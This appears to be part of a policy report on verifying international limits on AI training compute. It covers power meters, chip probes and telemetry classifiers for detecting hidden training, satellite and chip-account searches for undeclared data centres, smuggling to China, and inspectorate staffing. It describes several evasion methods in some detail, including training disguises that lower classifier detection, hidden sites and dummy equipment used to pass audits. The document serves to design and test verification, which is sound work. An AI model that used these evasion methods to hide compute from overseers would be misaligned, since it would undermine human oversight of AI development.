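
The detector responds to a cycle in the power, whatever causes it. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five non-training loads, including queries arriving in regular bursts, a non-AI program that repeats the same calculation, and a controller that adjusts the power supply. They then tested three more elaborate classifiers on these loads. All three had perfectly separated training from ordinary query-answering, but each labelled at least 97% of the recordings of every simulated load as training.

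More data from the same meter would not help, because a detector that measures only power must flag two loads equally often if they produce the same power pattern. The 0.1% false-alarm rate therefore applies to sites that mainly answer ordinary queries, while a compliant site with a regular cycle could set off the alarm every day. If cheating is rare, a few such sites would make most alarms false.

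Inspectors could keep a list of the known cycles at each site that don't come from training, as physicists do for interference in gravitational-wave detectors. They would have to examine the hardware to compile the list, and an operator who knew what was on it could exploit it. The meter also can't distinguish a permitted small training run from a forbidden large one, so on its own it suits sites where the operator has declared no training.

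### What the simulation leaves out

Ko and Zhu found that their simulated training loads looked like publicly available recordings, but they could not test the match numerically because operators keep site measurements secret. The model of query-answering has weaker support, because Kimpson and colleagues built it themselves and have not checked it against measurements. Cheerla reviewed 160 documents on the electrical behaviour of data centres and found no model of a specific site that had correctly predicted a measured disturbance it had not been fitted to. Those models concern reactions to grid faults, which is a different problem, but they suffer from the same shortage of data, so their record is a reason for caution here.

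Real cycles may also be slower than the simulated ones. According to *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026), measurements of large jobs on H100 chips show swings that repeat every one second to tens of seconds. The detector searches only for cycles of about 0.6 to 3.3 seconds. Inspectors could extend this range, but they would need longer frames.

A more serious problem is that grid operators want these swings to disappear. Cheerla reports that the utility Southern Company limits a site's power swings to 10 megawatts at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 cycles per second, which covers the detector's whole range. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta cluster of 83,000 chips with a planned power limit of roughly 960 watts a chip, or about 80 megawatts in total. If the draw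 fell by 30% in each cycle, as in Ko and Zhu's model, the swing would be about 24 megawatts, and the cluster's operator would have to smooth it under a limit like Southern Company's.

The largest sites are the most likely to have a legitimate reason to smooth their power draw. *EasyRider* presents a power supply that does this inside the rack, using batteries and filters. Kimpson and colleagues did not simulate complete smoothing, but they point out that a meter between the batteries and the chips would still record the cycle in the chips' power draw. If the batteries are in the racks, inspectors would have to put their meters there too.

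### Probes and counters on individual chips

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, put the sensor much closer to the chip. They clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the current about ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 openly available language models and 25 non-AI tasks, then trained a classifier to label each one as training, query-answering or non-AI work. The classifier was right 97% of the time on models left out of its training data. Always guessing "training", the most common label, would have been right 55% of the time.

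On a single chip, the clearest sign of training is the weight update, when the chip draws less power and its current varies in a distinctive way. Gargiulo and Kulp made 680 recordings of training under four disguises, and tested a classifier on each disguise after fitting it to the other three. It detected training in at least 99% of recordings for three of the disguises but only 48–88% for the fourth. Adding a rule that looks for the weight update raised the figure for the fourth to at least 98%, but they had designed the rule with that disguise in mind, so this result is weak evidence of how well the method would detect training under a new disguise. The disguises reduced training speed by 28–69%, so a run would take between 1.4 and 3.3 times as long.

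In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) detected training without extra hardware. They read nine built-in counters, including power, temperature and memory use, once a second in 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip. Their classifier was right 98.2% of the time and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work as training. Always answering "training" would have been right about 62% of the time, since that was the share of runs that were training.

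The researchers then alternately improved the disguises and the classifier over five rounds. In the last round, they designed the disguises using knowledge of how the classifier worked, and it caught only 43–87% of the cases it had not already learned. On machines with several chips, it caught at least 99.6% of new disguises, apparently because the traffic between chips reveals training. This is encouraging because a run above any likely threshold needs thousands of chips, but the largest machine they tested had only eight.

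Operators can tamper with ordinary counters, so Rahman and Tajdari assume tamper-resistant ones, a signed connection to the inspectors and protected monitoring software. In a test on one desktop computer, an external meter detected extra power use from some disguises that the AI chip's counters did not register at all. These disguises pushed the power used by everything except the chip to 180–230 watts, compared with 68–80 watts for ordinary AI and scientific work.

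A classifier that scores well on one set of recordings may not score as well on another. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* reports that a detector fitted only to the training of one family of language models also recognised the training of another, which is somewhat reassuring. But when Kimpson applied Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers to his own recordings from the same type of chip, the version trained on disguised workloads labelled every recording of a model reading prompts as training. The other version classified most of those recordings correctly but completely missed one kind of hidden training. An inspectorate would need to test its classifier on each site's ordinary work before relying on it.

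### Comparing a chip with its declared work

Kimpson recorded the current drawn by one H200 during the activities its operator had declared, which were generating text, processing prompts and idling. The detector was given no examples of training. It scores how unusual each later five-second window is relative to those recordings, and raises an alarm when three out of five consecutive windows exceed a threshold.

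In 23.4 hours of recordings, the detector flagged at least 99.9% of windows that contained training, including training under five kinds of disguise. On the test day, it caught all 188 hidden episodes, with a median delay of three seconds. The episodes lasted between five seconds and four minutes. The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

The false-alarm figure is weak evidence of reliability, because the chip was active for only about half an hour of that time. The detector raised no alarms in that half hour, but this is statistically compatible with a rate of up to six false alarms an hour. Even one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean more than 1,000 an hour at a site with 10,000 chips. Inspectors would have to look for alarms from many chips at once, and nobody has tested how well that works.

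The method also depends on good recordings of the declared work. With recordings from a single day, the detector flagged 29% of ordinary text generation on other days, so inspectors should record over several days. They also have to make sure that no training takes place during the recording. When training made up about 5% of the recordings used to set the alarm threshold, the detector missed one kind of hidden training completely but still flagged more than 99% of openly run training. Testing the detector on an ordinary training job would not have revealed this fault, so the test job has to resemble the training that an operator might hide.

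An alarm from this detector means only that the chip did something its operator had not declared. The alarm was on 99.8% of the time during undeclared non-AI work. This may help an inspectorate, which can treat the undeclared work as a breach of the duty to declare without first proving that it was training.

### How much computing a power meter can miss

A compute threshold concerns the amount of training, which is harder to infer from power than its presence. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work could fit within the uncertainty of an energy reading. The operator declares some work, but its energy cost per operation depends on the number format and the data. The energy reading therefore allows:

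hidden operations ≤ (cost range × declared operations + uncertainty in overhead) / lowest cost of a hidden operation

On an Nvidia A100, the declared operations used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) each, and the least energy-intensive hidden ones used 0.51. The difference between the highest and lowest declared figures is enough energy for about (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51, or 2.1, hidden operations per declared one, before counting the overhead. Hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free.

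With both limits applied, the meter can't rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chip's capacity in the worst case. The figure can exceed one because the chip handles some number formats faster than the declared format. A real operator may not be able to reach this upper bound, but the researchers did hide work equal to 0.41 of capacity in a test. If the A100 figures held for the example cluster, which has a capacity of 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 90 days, hiding that share would conceal 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than three times the threshold of 10²⁵.

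Additional checks and assumptions lower the bound to 0.059, or 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold. But inspectors would have to rerun the declared work and know the chip's clock speed, which they cannot reliably determine with any available method. They would also have to assume that the hidden work resembles one of two cases measured in the study. Power readings can therefore help show that a site is training, but inspectors will need other evidence to determine how much, such as recorded network traffic and repeated computations.

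### Where to put the sensor

| Sensor | Position | What inspectors have to trust | What it could reveal | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site meter (Kimpson and colleagues) | On the site's power supply | Their own meter, and that no cable bypasses it | When the site is busy, and the length of its training cycle | Simulated data |
| Current probe and examples of training (Gargiulo and Kulp) | On a chip's power cables | Their own probe, and continued access to the machine | Possibly the model's design | One chip |
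| Current probe and recordings of declared work (Kimpson) | On a chip's power cables | The probe, and recordings free of training | The same, and the pattern of each declared task | One chip |
| Built-in counters (Rahman and Tajdari) | Inside the chip | The chip, its software and the connection | How hard each chip works and how much memory it uses | Up to eight chips |

Rahman and Tajdari describe their counters as privacy-preserving because they don't read weights, training data or code. That description is fair at nine readings a second, though a rival could still learn how busy a laboratory is. Fast probes are more dangerous. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier research in which physical signals from chips revealed the structure and weights of neural networks, and even users' text. Raw probe recordings should therefore stay inside a sealed computer like the one described earlier. An inspectorate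 could also use a slower probe, since Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier was still right about 95% of the time at 38,000 readings a second.

The site meter reveals the least and needs the fewest devices, so it makes sense as the first check. Inspectors could then put probes on a random sample of chips at sites where the meter triggers an alert. The built-in counters are better suited to a cloud company checking on its customers than to rival states checking on each other.

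### The missing field trial

Kimpson and colleagues plan to replace their simulated data with measurements of real training on many chips, but don't yet have the equipment. A decisive trial would take place at a working site with thousands of chips, with meters running at the same time at the grid connection, the power panels and a sample of the chips. Metering the panels is practical, since Meta already relies on sensors in panels that each supply up to 197.5 kilowatts at the site Ardestani and colleagues describe.

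A referee would draw up a secret schedule of training, query-answering and innocent work that has a regular cycle. The schedule would also set when the smoothing equipment is on or off. One team would try to hide the training, and another would have to set its alarm thresholds in advance and judge the readings without seeing the schedule.

A trial at a single site could show whether the training cycle is still detectable in the combined load of real equipment, and at which meter it disappears, but it could not confirm the false-alarm rate. Ninety compliant days without an alarm would show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 3.3% a day. Showing that it is below 0.1% a day would take about 3,000 such days, for example a month across 100 sites. Operators would have to let inspectors' meters run during ordinary business, so governments could include this stage in a pilot agreement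 before they attach any penalty to an alarm.

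## Field observation: finding undeclared chips and data centres

Inspectors can attach meters and recorders only to data centres they know about. To find the others, they would have to start with what outsiders can learn from buildings, electricity use, trade, chip sales and people who disclose information. Epoch AI, an American research organisation, has been listing the world's AI data centres in this way, mostly from public sources. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the list had 86 sites in September 2026. Its *Methodology* estimates that the list covered 46% of global AI computing capacity on 3 December, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%.

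Most of the missing capacity is probably not secret. Epoch AI leaves out most sites that opened before 2024 and concentrates on the biggest, though it warns that sites below 100 megawatts could together hold a lot of computing capacity. The 46% figure comes from one team's search for sites whose operators were mostly not hiding them, so it can't be used to estimate the chance of finding a site whose owner wants to conceal it.

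### Buildings, cooling and power

Epoch AI's leads on data centres come largely from announcements, news reports and social media. After reading that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers searched satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land. They recognised the buildings because the site resembled one of Amazon's in Indiana. Searching a whole country without such a lead would be much harder.

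Three features together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse: cooling units on the roof or around the walls, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation. To estimate a site's size, Epoch AI counts the cooling units and fans, works out how much heat they can remove, converts that to electrical power, and divides by the power each chip needs. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, seven towers with two large fans each implied 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Epoch AI expects its estimates of the power available to a site's computers to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80% of the time. Mistaking the type of cooling causes bigger errors, such as an implausible estimate of 1.5 gigawatts for one building at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin.

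Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* applies the method to a Chinese site in Inner Mongolia. Land clearing began in October 2023, and the first building was running by June 2025. The researchers inferred that it was running partly from coloured smears on the cooling fans, which appear when the blades move between a satellite's exposures for different colours. At other buildings they looked for water vapour and parked cars. By August 2026 they put the site at 170 megawatts, or between about 120 and 240 with the usual margin of error. Horinger was an easy case, though, because an official ceremony had marked the start of construction.

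Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, propose searching with infrared cameras, because chips give off heat that is hard to mask. They also list ways to evade a search, such as building underground, pumping the heat into a large body of water, or putting the data centre inside a power plant. Some undisguised sites are also hard to assess. For example, Amazon's standard data centre building can hold tens of thousands of chips but has no obvious fans outside.

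Construction records help more in some countries than in others. Data centre operators in the United States need air-quality permits for their diesel generators, and the applications often give the generators' capacity and sometimes include blueprints. For China, staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the available figures as lower bounds because coverage is limited and the country's computing infrastructure is opaque. An inspectorate that relied on open sources would learn much more about data centres in the United States than in China. A duty to report building permits and planned power connections would narrow that gap.

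Inspectors would also need a published procedure for reading the images, since an accused state will want to check their reasoning. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch AI's public methodology doesn't explain this step in detail.

### The chip account

Inspectors can also start from the chips and ask which ones they have not found:

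chips not located = chips made − chips located − chips scrapped

This is the same kind of subtraction as the material balance in Iraq, and a small percentage error in one of the large numbers can be bigger than the result. Suppose that manufacturers have made 20 million chips, inspectors have located 18.7 million, and owners have scrapped 1 million, which leaves 300,000 unaccounted for. If the production figure is wrong by up to 5%, the true remainder could be anywhere from zero to 1.3 million.

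Public production figures are less accurate than that. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the upper bound of most 90% intervals is about twice the lower bound. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's chip sales by dividing revenue by estimated prices. Its *Methodology* for these sales figures compares the result with a statement by Nvidia's chief executive that the company had shipped 3 million Blackwell chips by October 2025, excluding China. The model gave 2.54 million. The 460,000-chip difference comes from the estimate and is larger than the remainder in the example.

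The number of chips that have been located is also uncertain. Epoch AI measures the world's stock in H100-equivalents, which rate each chip by its peak speed relative to Nvidia's H100. It estimates that about 20 million had been sold by the end of 2025 and that about 16 million were running, assuming installation takes three months. The other 4 million would have been in transit, in storage or waiting for power.

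Epoch AI does not subtract scrapped chips, because it thinks there have been few so far. An inspectorate would have to subtract them, and an owner could then hide 300,000 chips by reporting them as scrapped. The mandate should therefore count a chip as scrapped only if inspectors have seen it destroyed or examined the remains.

An official account could be far more accurate than these estimates, because manufacturers know what they ship. If they gave inspectors the identity of every chip, inspectors could list the specific chips that were unaccounted for and question each one's last known owner. For chips made before the agreement, inspectors would have to reconstruct years of resales. Those chips would still work, but their share of total computing power would shrink. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the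 whole stock grows at that rate, chips from before the agreement would provide only 16% of its computing power after two years.

### Chips that smugglers took to China

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, so smuggling is the closest thing to a field test of a chip account. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The researchers started with publicly alleged cases, which total nearly 300,000, adjusted for false allegations and unreported smuggling, and combined the result with an estimate based on sellers inside China.

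The adjustment for undetected smuggling matters most. The researchers assume that between 10% and 80% of smuggling is detected, with a central guess of 25% based partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud. At those rates, 300,000 known chips would mean a total of 375,000 at the upper rate and 3 million at the lower one. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the American think tank CNAS, gives an earlier estimate of 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. Epoch AI's figure for that year is similar, but Epoch AI took much of its model of Chinese sellers from CNAS, so the agreement is weak confirmation.

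Two cases make up almost 90% of the alleged total. In March 2026 US authorities arrested a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer and two colleagues over a scheme worth $2.5 billion. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* recounts that the three allegedly used false documents and dummy equipment to pass audits. Dummy equipment could also fool inspectors who counted servers without checking which chips were inside.

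The other case is a small-scale example of chip accounting. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has shown publicly where the other 50,000 or so went, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that Megaspeed diverted none of them.

Convictions cover far fewer chips. In October 2025 a Houston businessman and his company pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million worth of chips, according to The Cipher Brief's *How China Built AI Dominance on Stolen American Silicon*. The export controls that Washington tightened in November 2026 require licences for AI chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and cap the computing that Chinese firms can rent, according to ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*. A chip account would not reveal such renting,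 because it shows where the chips are but not who uses them.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At about $31,000 a chip, the average in the Super Micro case, the difference would pay for roughly 100,000 chips. Epoch AI calls the pattern consistent with smuggling but gives no error range. Some of the gap could arise because the two customs services classify the same goods differently. The comparison also works only if at least one country keeps honest records. Chinese customs had little reason to hide these chips because selling them is legal in China, but a government equipping a forbidden project would have reason to hide its imports.

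Documents that name individual chips reveal very little. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit, searched six months of government records. It traced 56 chips bought through Chinese research institutions in that period, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. C4ADS warned that its findings "almost certainly understate" the true volume.

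### Are 99% of chips in places that states could declare?

In 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a plan for an agreement between the United States and China. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's authors, report the claim that about 99% of AI-relevant computing sits in large data centres that states could declare. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026) says the two governments would track 98.5% of chips.

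Outside observation can't confirm that 99% of chips are in large buildings, because Epoch AI's list, with 46% coverage, is far too incomplete. According to Epoch AI, five American companies held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. This concentration makes it plausible that most chips are in large buildings, but for the 99% figure to hold, almost all of the other 29% would have to be in such buildings too.

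Smuggling is a better test of the 98.5% target. Epoch AI's range of 290,000 to 1.6 million smuggled H100-equivalents is about 1.5% to 8% of the 20 million sold by the end of 2025, so even the low end would use up the plan's allowance for untracked chips. Many smuggled chips may well be in large Chinese data centres, which would fit the 99% claim. But to reach 98.5%, Beijing would have to declare chips that its companies obtained in breach of American law, and it would probably want a promise that nobody would be punished for them. An amnesty for chips declared by a fixed date might therefore bring more chips into the count than better satellites would. The target is reasonable for two cooperating governments, but nothing observed so far suggests that searchers could reach it without their help.

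### If 300,000 chips were missing

Suppose the parties met the target with a stock of 20 million chips. The missing 1.5% would be 300,000. If someone gathered them in one place and each did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, as in the earlier example:

300,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second

10²⁵ / (1.2 × 10²⁰) ≈ 83,000 seconds, or about 23 hours

The same percentage would allow more missing chips every year as the stock grows. If the stock has grown 2.5-fold since the end of 2025, 1.5% is now 750,000 chips, which would need about nine hours.

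Preparing such a run would take much longer than the run itself. According to Epoch AI, the largest AI data centre in the world in June 2025 had 300,000 H100-equivalents. One Chinese dealer told reporters that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time. At that rate, a buyer would need at least a thousand orders to reach that total. A few diversions on the scale of the Super Micro case would be quicker, but they would leave larger gaps in the manufacturer's accounts.

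The chips would also need about 510 megawatts of power. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, and by Epoch AI's factors for servers, networks and cooling, 300,000 of them need about 365 megawatts for the computing equipment alone. Removing the heat would take 12 to 17 cooling towers like the ones in Omaha. At Epoch AI's average cost, the building, land and power connections would cost about $4.4 billion, excluding the chips. Horinger's first building took 20 months from land clearing to operation, so inspectors would have a much better chance of spotting the construction than the 23-hour run. The chance is smaller if the state converts a factory that already has a large power supply.

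Spreading the chips over 30 sites would make each site much harder to see. A site with 10,000 chips needs about 17 megawatts, which is unremarkable for a factory, and could still reach 10²⁵ FLOP on its own in 29 days. The sites could also train one model together, though sending data between them would slow the training somewhat. Even at a tenth of their normal efficiency, they would together reach 10²⁵ FLOP in under ten days.

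But more sites need more staff and more deliveries, which create more chances of discovery. If each of the 30 sites had an independent 5% chance of discovery in a year, inspectors would have a 79% chance of finding at least one. A single site would hold only a thirtieth of the chips, though its staff and purchase records might lead inspectors to the rest.

Rodriguez and Cox also report the view that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with declared projects. This is convincing if the declared projects continue to advance, because they would have more than 60 times as many chips as a covert project with 1.5% of the world's total. The argument is much weaker under a treaty that holds everyone else below 10²⁵ FLOP, because the covert project could then take the lead.

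### Whistleblowers

An insider can reveal who is using a building, for what, and since when, which a satellite image can't show. For a secret site, potential informants include electricians, cooling suppliers and freight companies as well as AI researchers. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes simple and ready to use, but call their effectiveness unclear.

Wasil and colleagues recommend rewards, anonymous channels, legal support and cross-border protection for informants. Their model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10–30% of the resulting penalties. After three people exposed the misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch, the firm settled for $415 million and the informants received $83 million. An inspectorate would have no fines to share, so member states would have to fund the rewards. People who inform on their own government may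 value safe resettlement abroad with their whole family more than money.

Wasil and colleagues suggest regular in-person interviews in case a state keeps its employees from contacting inspectors. But inspectors can't summon the staff of a site they don't know about. They could ask developers at declared sites which colleagues had left and where they went. They would need to check the answers, because informants can lie. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the United States relied on a defector, code-named Curveball, who had made up a story about mobile biological weapons laboratories.

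States would also use their own intelligence agencies. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommended in 2026 that US agencies develop ways to monitor foreign AI computing unilaterally. But agencies may refuse to reveal their sources, which would leave an inspectorate with an address to visit but no evidence it could publish.

### Sites that nobody has found

The IAEA has had to rely on others to find secret nuclear sites. Wasil and colleagues note that it routinely uses satellite images to check states' reports and plan inspections. But an Iranian opposition group publicly revealed the Natanz enrichment plant in 2002, and Western intelligence agencies knew of a second Iranian plant, at Fordow, before Iran declared it in 2009. Israel bombed a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007, and the United States gave the IAEA its evidence only the following year.

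A 510-megawatt data centre would be easier to spot than an enrichment plant, which can run on a few megawatts inside a mountain. A 17-megawatt cluster might be about as hard to spot as the plant. Nuclear inspectors have one advantage, because uranium particles can reveal enrichment long after it has stopped, while an emptied data centre holds no trace of past training.

Statisticians can sometimes estimate how many items a search has missed by comparing two independent searches. Suppose one team finds 80 data centres from satellite images, another finds 60 from electricity records, and 48 are on both lists. The second team found 60% of the first team's sites. If it also found 60% of all sites, there would be 100 in total. The two lists together contain 92, so there would be eight that neither team found.

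Comparing two search teams' lists can give an estimate of the number of ordinary sites, but a state that builds a secret site will try to keep it off both lists. If the lists give an estimate of 100 sites and the state hides another 20 from both teams, the estimate is still 100. Inspectors therefore can't calculate the number of hidden sites from the number found, and a search that finds no hidden sites may mean that there are none or that the state hid them well.

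An inspectorate can at least measure how well it finds sites that nobody is hiding, by having its analysts search regions where a referee already knows every data centre. If they found 27 of 30 sites above 50 megawatts but only 8 of 30 between 10 and 20 megawatts, the inspectorate should publish both results beside any statement that it has found no undeclared sites. The mandate should require this, because governments would otherwise tend to conclude from such a statement that no undeclared sites exist.

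## Administrative records: staff, money and independence

An inspectorate would need a permanent staff and a dependable income to search for hidden data centres and check declared ones. Existing inspectorates' records give a rough idea of how large both would have to be. The two UN bodies that inspected Iraq, UNSCOM and its successor UNMOVIC, also documented candidly how borrowed staff and intelligence can damage an inspectorate.

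### What working inspectorates have

IAEA inspectors spent more than 14,000 calendar days in the field in 2025, at more than 1,400 facilities and other locations, and the agency drew conclusions for 179 states. Grossi gave these figures to the UN Security Council in October 2026, according to Anews. They average about ten field days per location per year, though plants that handle plutonium get far more and small laboratories far less. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field.

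The IAEA's regular operating budget is €436.1 million, according to *Programa y Presupuesto para 2026-2027*, the Spanish edition of its budget. The English edition, *The Agency’s Programme and Budget 2026–2027*, lists nuclear verification as one major programme alongside others for nuclear power, safety and development. The €436.1 million is therefore an upper limit on what the regular budget spends on inspection.

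The OPCW has about 100 inspectors, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, and limits their service to seven years.

### How many inspectors 300 sites would need

Suppose that a compute inspectorate sends three inspectors to each of 300 declared sites four times a year, for five days at a time:

300 × 4 × 3 × 5 = 18,000 person-days a year

If each inspector spends 120 days a year in the field and the rest on travel, training and reports, the inspectorate needs 150 inspectors. These 300 sites would take more field time than the IAEA spends worldwide, because each would get 60 days a year instead of ten. With 1,325 sites, the upper estimate for data centres above 10 megawatts, the same schedule would need about 660 inspectors.

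In five days, three inspectors spending ten minutes on each server could check 720 of the 1,250 servers at the example site if they did nothing else. So routine visits would have to consist of sampling chips, checking seals and servicing instruments. A complete first count of 20 million chips, at eight to a server, would take about 52,000 person-days, or almost three years of field time for all 150 inspectors.

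The inspectorate would therefore need many more people in its first year than later. UNMOVIC had a similar problem, and its *Observations and Lessons Learned* describes the solution, a roster of specialists from more than 50 countries whom UNMOVIC trained in advance and hired on short-term UN contracts when it needed them. Between late November 2002 and mid-March 2003, UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, 88 of which nobody had inspected before. But it had spent two years preparing, and it admits that its inspections could have been more thorough with more time.

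Resident inspectors would be much more expensive. Keeping one on duty around the clock means filling 1,095 eight-hour shifts a year, which takes five people if each works 220 shifts.

| Arrangement | Inspectors | Annual pay at $130,000 each | Annual pay at $500,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to 300 sites | 150 | $20 million | $75 million |
| Visits, plus one resident post at the 30 largest sites | 300 | $39 million | $150 million |
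| Visits, plus one resident post at all 300 sites | 1,650 | $215 million | $825 million |

A resident inspector could investigate an alarm within minutes and watch the operator's staff open servers for repairs, which the example site would need several times a day. Resident inspectors are probably worth the money at the largest sites with permission to train, where a forbidden run could finish between two visits. Elsewhere, the money is better spent on instruments. In the Uppsala treaty dataset, international inspectorates use remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of states that inspect each other. Andersson Sundén and colleagues would make remote monitoring the main form of checking for AI too, with visits as a backup.

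Resident inspectors may also grow too friendly with the people they watch. The UN's monitoring teams in Iraq stayed for 90 to 100 days on average. Limiting stays to a similar length would reduce that risk, although each new team would need time to learn the site.

### Pay, secondment and company money

According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers who work on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. They point out that nuclear and chemical inspectors come from fields with fewer alternatives in the private sector.

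The pay gap makes recruitment hard, but closing it would be affordable. Paying all 150 inspectors like frontier engineers would cost between $75 million and $450 million a year. Most of them would not need that expertise, because technicians can count chips and check seals. If 30 specialists earned $1 million each and the other 120 inspectors earned $130,000 each, the total would be about $46 million. The harder problem may be political, since an international body would have to pay some engineers several times as much as its director.

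A seven-year limit on service would force a staff of 150 to replace at least 21 people a year. Andersson Sundén and colleagues blame the OPCW's limit for a brain drain. A limit has some merit for AI, because an engineer who left industry seven years ago would know little about current systems. UNMOVIC recommended combining permanent staff, who remember the history of each case, with specialists on short contracts. That would suit compute inspections better than a single limit for everyone.

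Secondment, in which an employer lends staff and keeps paying them, seems a cheap way around the pay gap. Governments seconded and paid almost all of UNSCOM's headquarters staff and inspectors. At first many sent their best experts, but over time they tended to offer less experienced people. Follow-up teams often included newcomers who had to learn the site from scratch. Iraq could also say that the inspectors worked for their own governments, whatever their actual loyalties.

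An engineer on loan from an AI company would have a further conflict of interest, because they would learn competitors' secrets during inspections and have a reason to be lenient with a company that might later hire them. The inspectorate could assign company staff only to testing equipment, or bar departing inspectors for a year, with pay, from joining any company they inspected.

Companies could fund posts more safely if they had no say in who filled them. The mandate could require every operator to pay the inspectorate a fixed fee based on the size of its site. A voluntary contribution would be worse, because a company could withdraw it after an unfavourable report.

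### How UNSCOM came to depend on a few governments

UNSCOM began work in 1991 without an approved budget. It relied on donations, matched by money from frozen Iraqi assets, and used vehicles, helicopters and crews that governments lent it. From 1996 it received 0.8% of the revenue from Iraqi oil sold under UN supervision, which let it start paying for things it had been borrowing.

UNSCOM also depended on governments for information. Rolf Ekeus, who led UNSCOM until 1997, describes this dependence in *Iraq: A New Approach* (2002), a collection of papers from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. More than 30 governments gave UNSCOM intelligence, but fewer than five did so regularly. The United States flew U-2 reconnaissance aircraft for UNSCOM, which owned the photographs but needed American approval to share them with other governments. UNSCOM had only two photo interpreters of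 its own, so it accepted help from Israel, one of Iraq's main enemies.

In 1996 UNSCOM began listening to communications inside Iraq to find out whether officials were moving equipment ahead of its inspectors. It needed help from supporting governments to run the system. Ekeus writes that "clumsy efforts" to use the system for other purposes did "some harm" to UNSCOM's credibility and gained the perpetrator nothing. He does not name the government, though American newspapers had already reported eavesdropping by US intelligence.

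In the same collection, Joseph Cirincione, an arms control specialist at Carnegie, judges the damage to be much greater. He argues that UNSCOM lost the Security Council's support and came to an end because of its special relationship with Washington and its reported part in espionage. Ekeus had a reason to play the affair down, since the listening began while he was in charge, but Cirincione overstates its effect. The Council was already divided in 1997, and Iraq had ended its cooperation before the newspaper reports of 1999, so those reports can't have stopped the inspections. They did make it much harder for UNSCOM to return.

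American or Chinese intelligence agencies could compromise a compute inspectorate in the same way. A device that records a data centre's traffic would be far more valuable to a spy than a radio receiver in Baghdad, and one proven case of misuse would give any operator a defensible reason to refuse access.

### What UNMOVIC changed

UNMOVIC employed its inspectors under UN contracts and kept about a third of UNSCOM's experienced staff. It bought most of its equipment, which also let inspectors train on it beforehand. It obtained satellite images from commercial suppliers, and by 2003 these could show details 60 centimetres across. It still accepted free reconnaissance flights from governments.

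UNMOVIC also set up one office to receive intelligence from governments and chose not to share its inspectors' findings in return, though it could ask governments questions. It concedes that this policy may have discouraged some governments from sharing intelligence.

Ekeus and Jessica Mathews, then Carnegie's president, thought the rule was a mistake. They argued that an intelligence agency needs to hear whether a tip was right so it can judge the source, and that it will stop helping if it never hears. Ekeus also recommended choosing the head of the information unit from Britain, Canada, Australia or New Zealand, because American agencies would trust someone from those countries. China would be very unlikely to accept that for an inspectorate with access to Chinese data centres.

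For compute, the one-way rule is still the safer choice, although they are right about the agencies' incentives. If a government names a building and learns a week later that its tip was correct, it has used the inspectorate to confirm a target. The inspectorate could partly address the incentive problem by giving each government one grade a year for all its tips. An agency would then learn roughly how useful its information had been without having individual locations confirmed, provided it had sent enough tips that the grade didn't reveal whether any particular one was correct.

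UNSCOM obtained records from companies that had supplied Iraq, and found them crucial for checking Iraqi declarations. Ekeus reports that governments allowed this only if UNSCOM kept the companies' identities from all other governments, including allies. Chip makers would probably want a similar promise before handing over customer lists.

### Analysis, laboratories and archives

At UNSCOM the same few people planned inspections, carried them out and assessed the results. They knew the sites well but had little time to study information from outside. UNMOVIC created separate divisions for operations and analysis and planned to rotate staff between them, but the divisions competed for the same experienced people because inspections and reports to the Security Council were due at the same time. A compute inspectorate with 150 inspectors should therefore budget separately for analysts.

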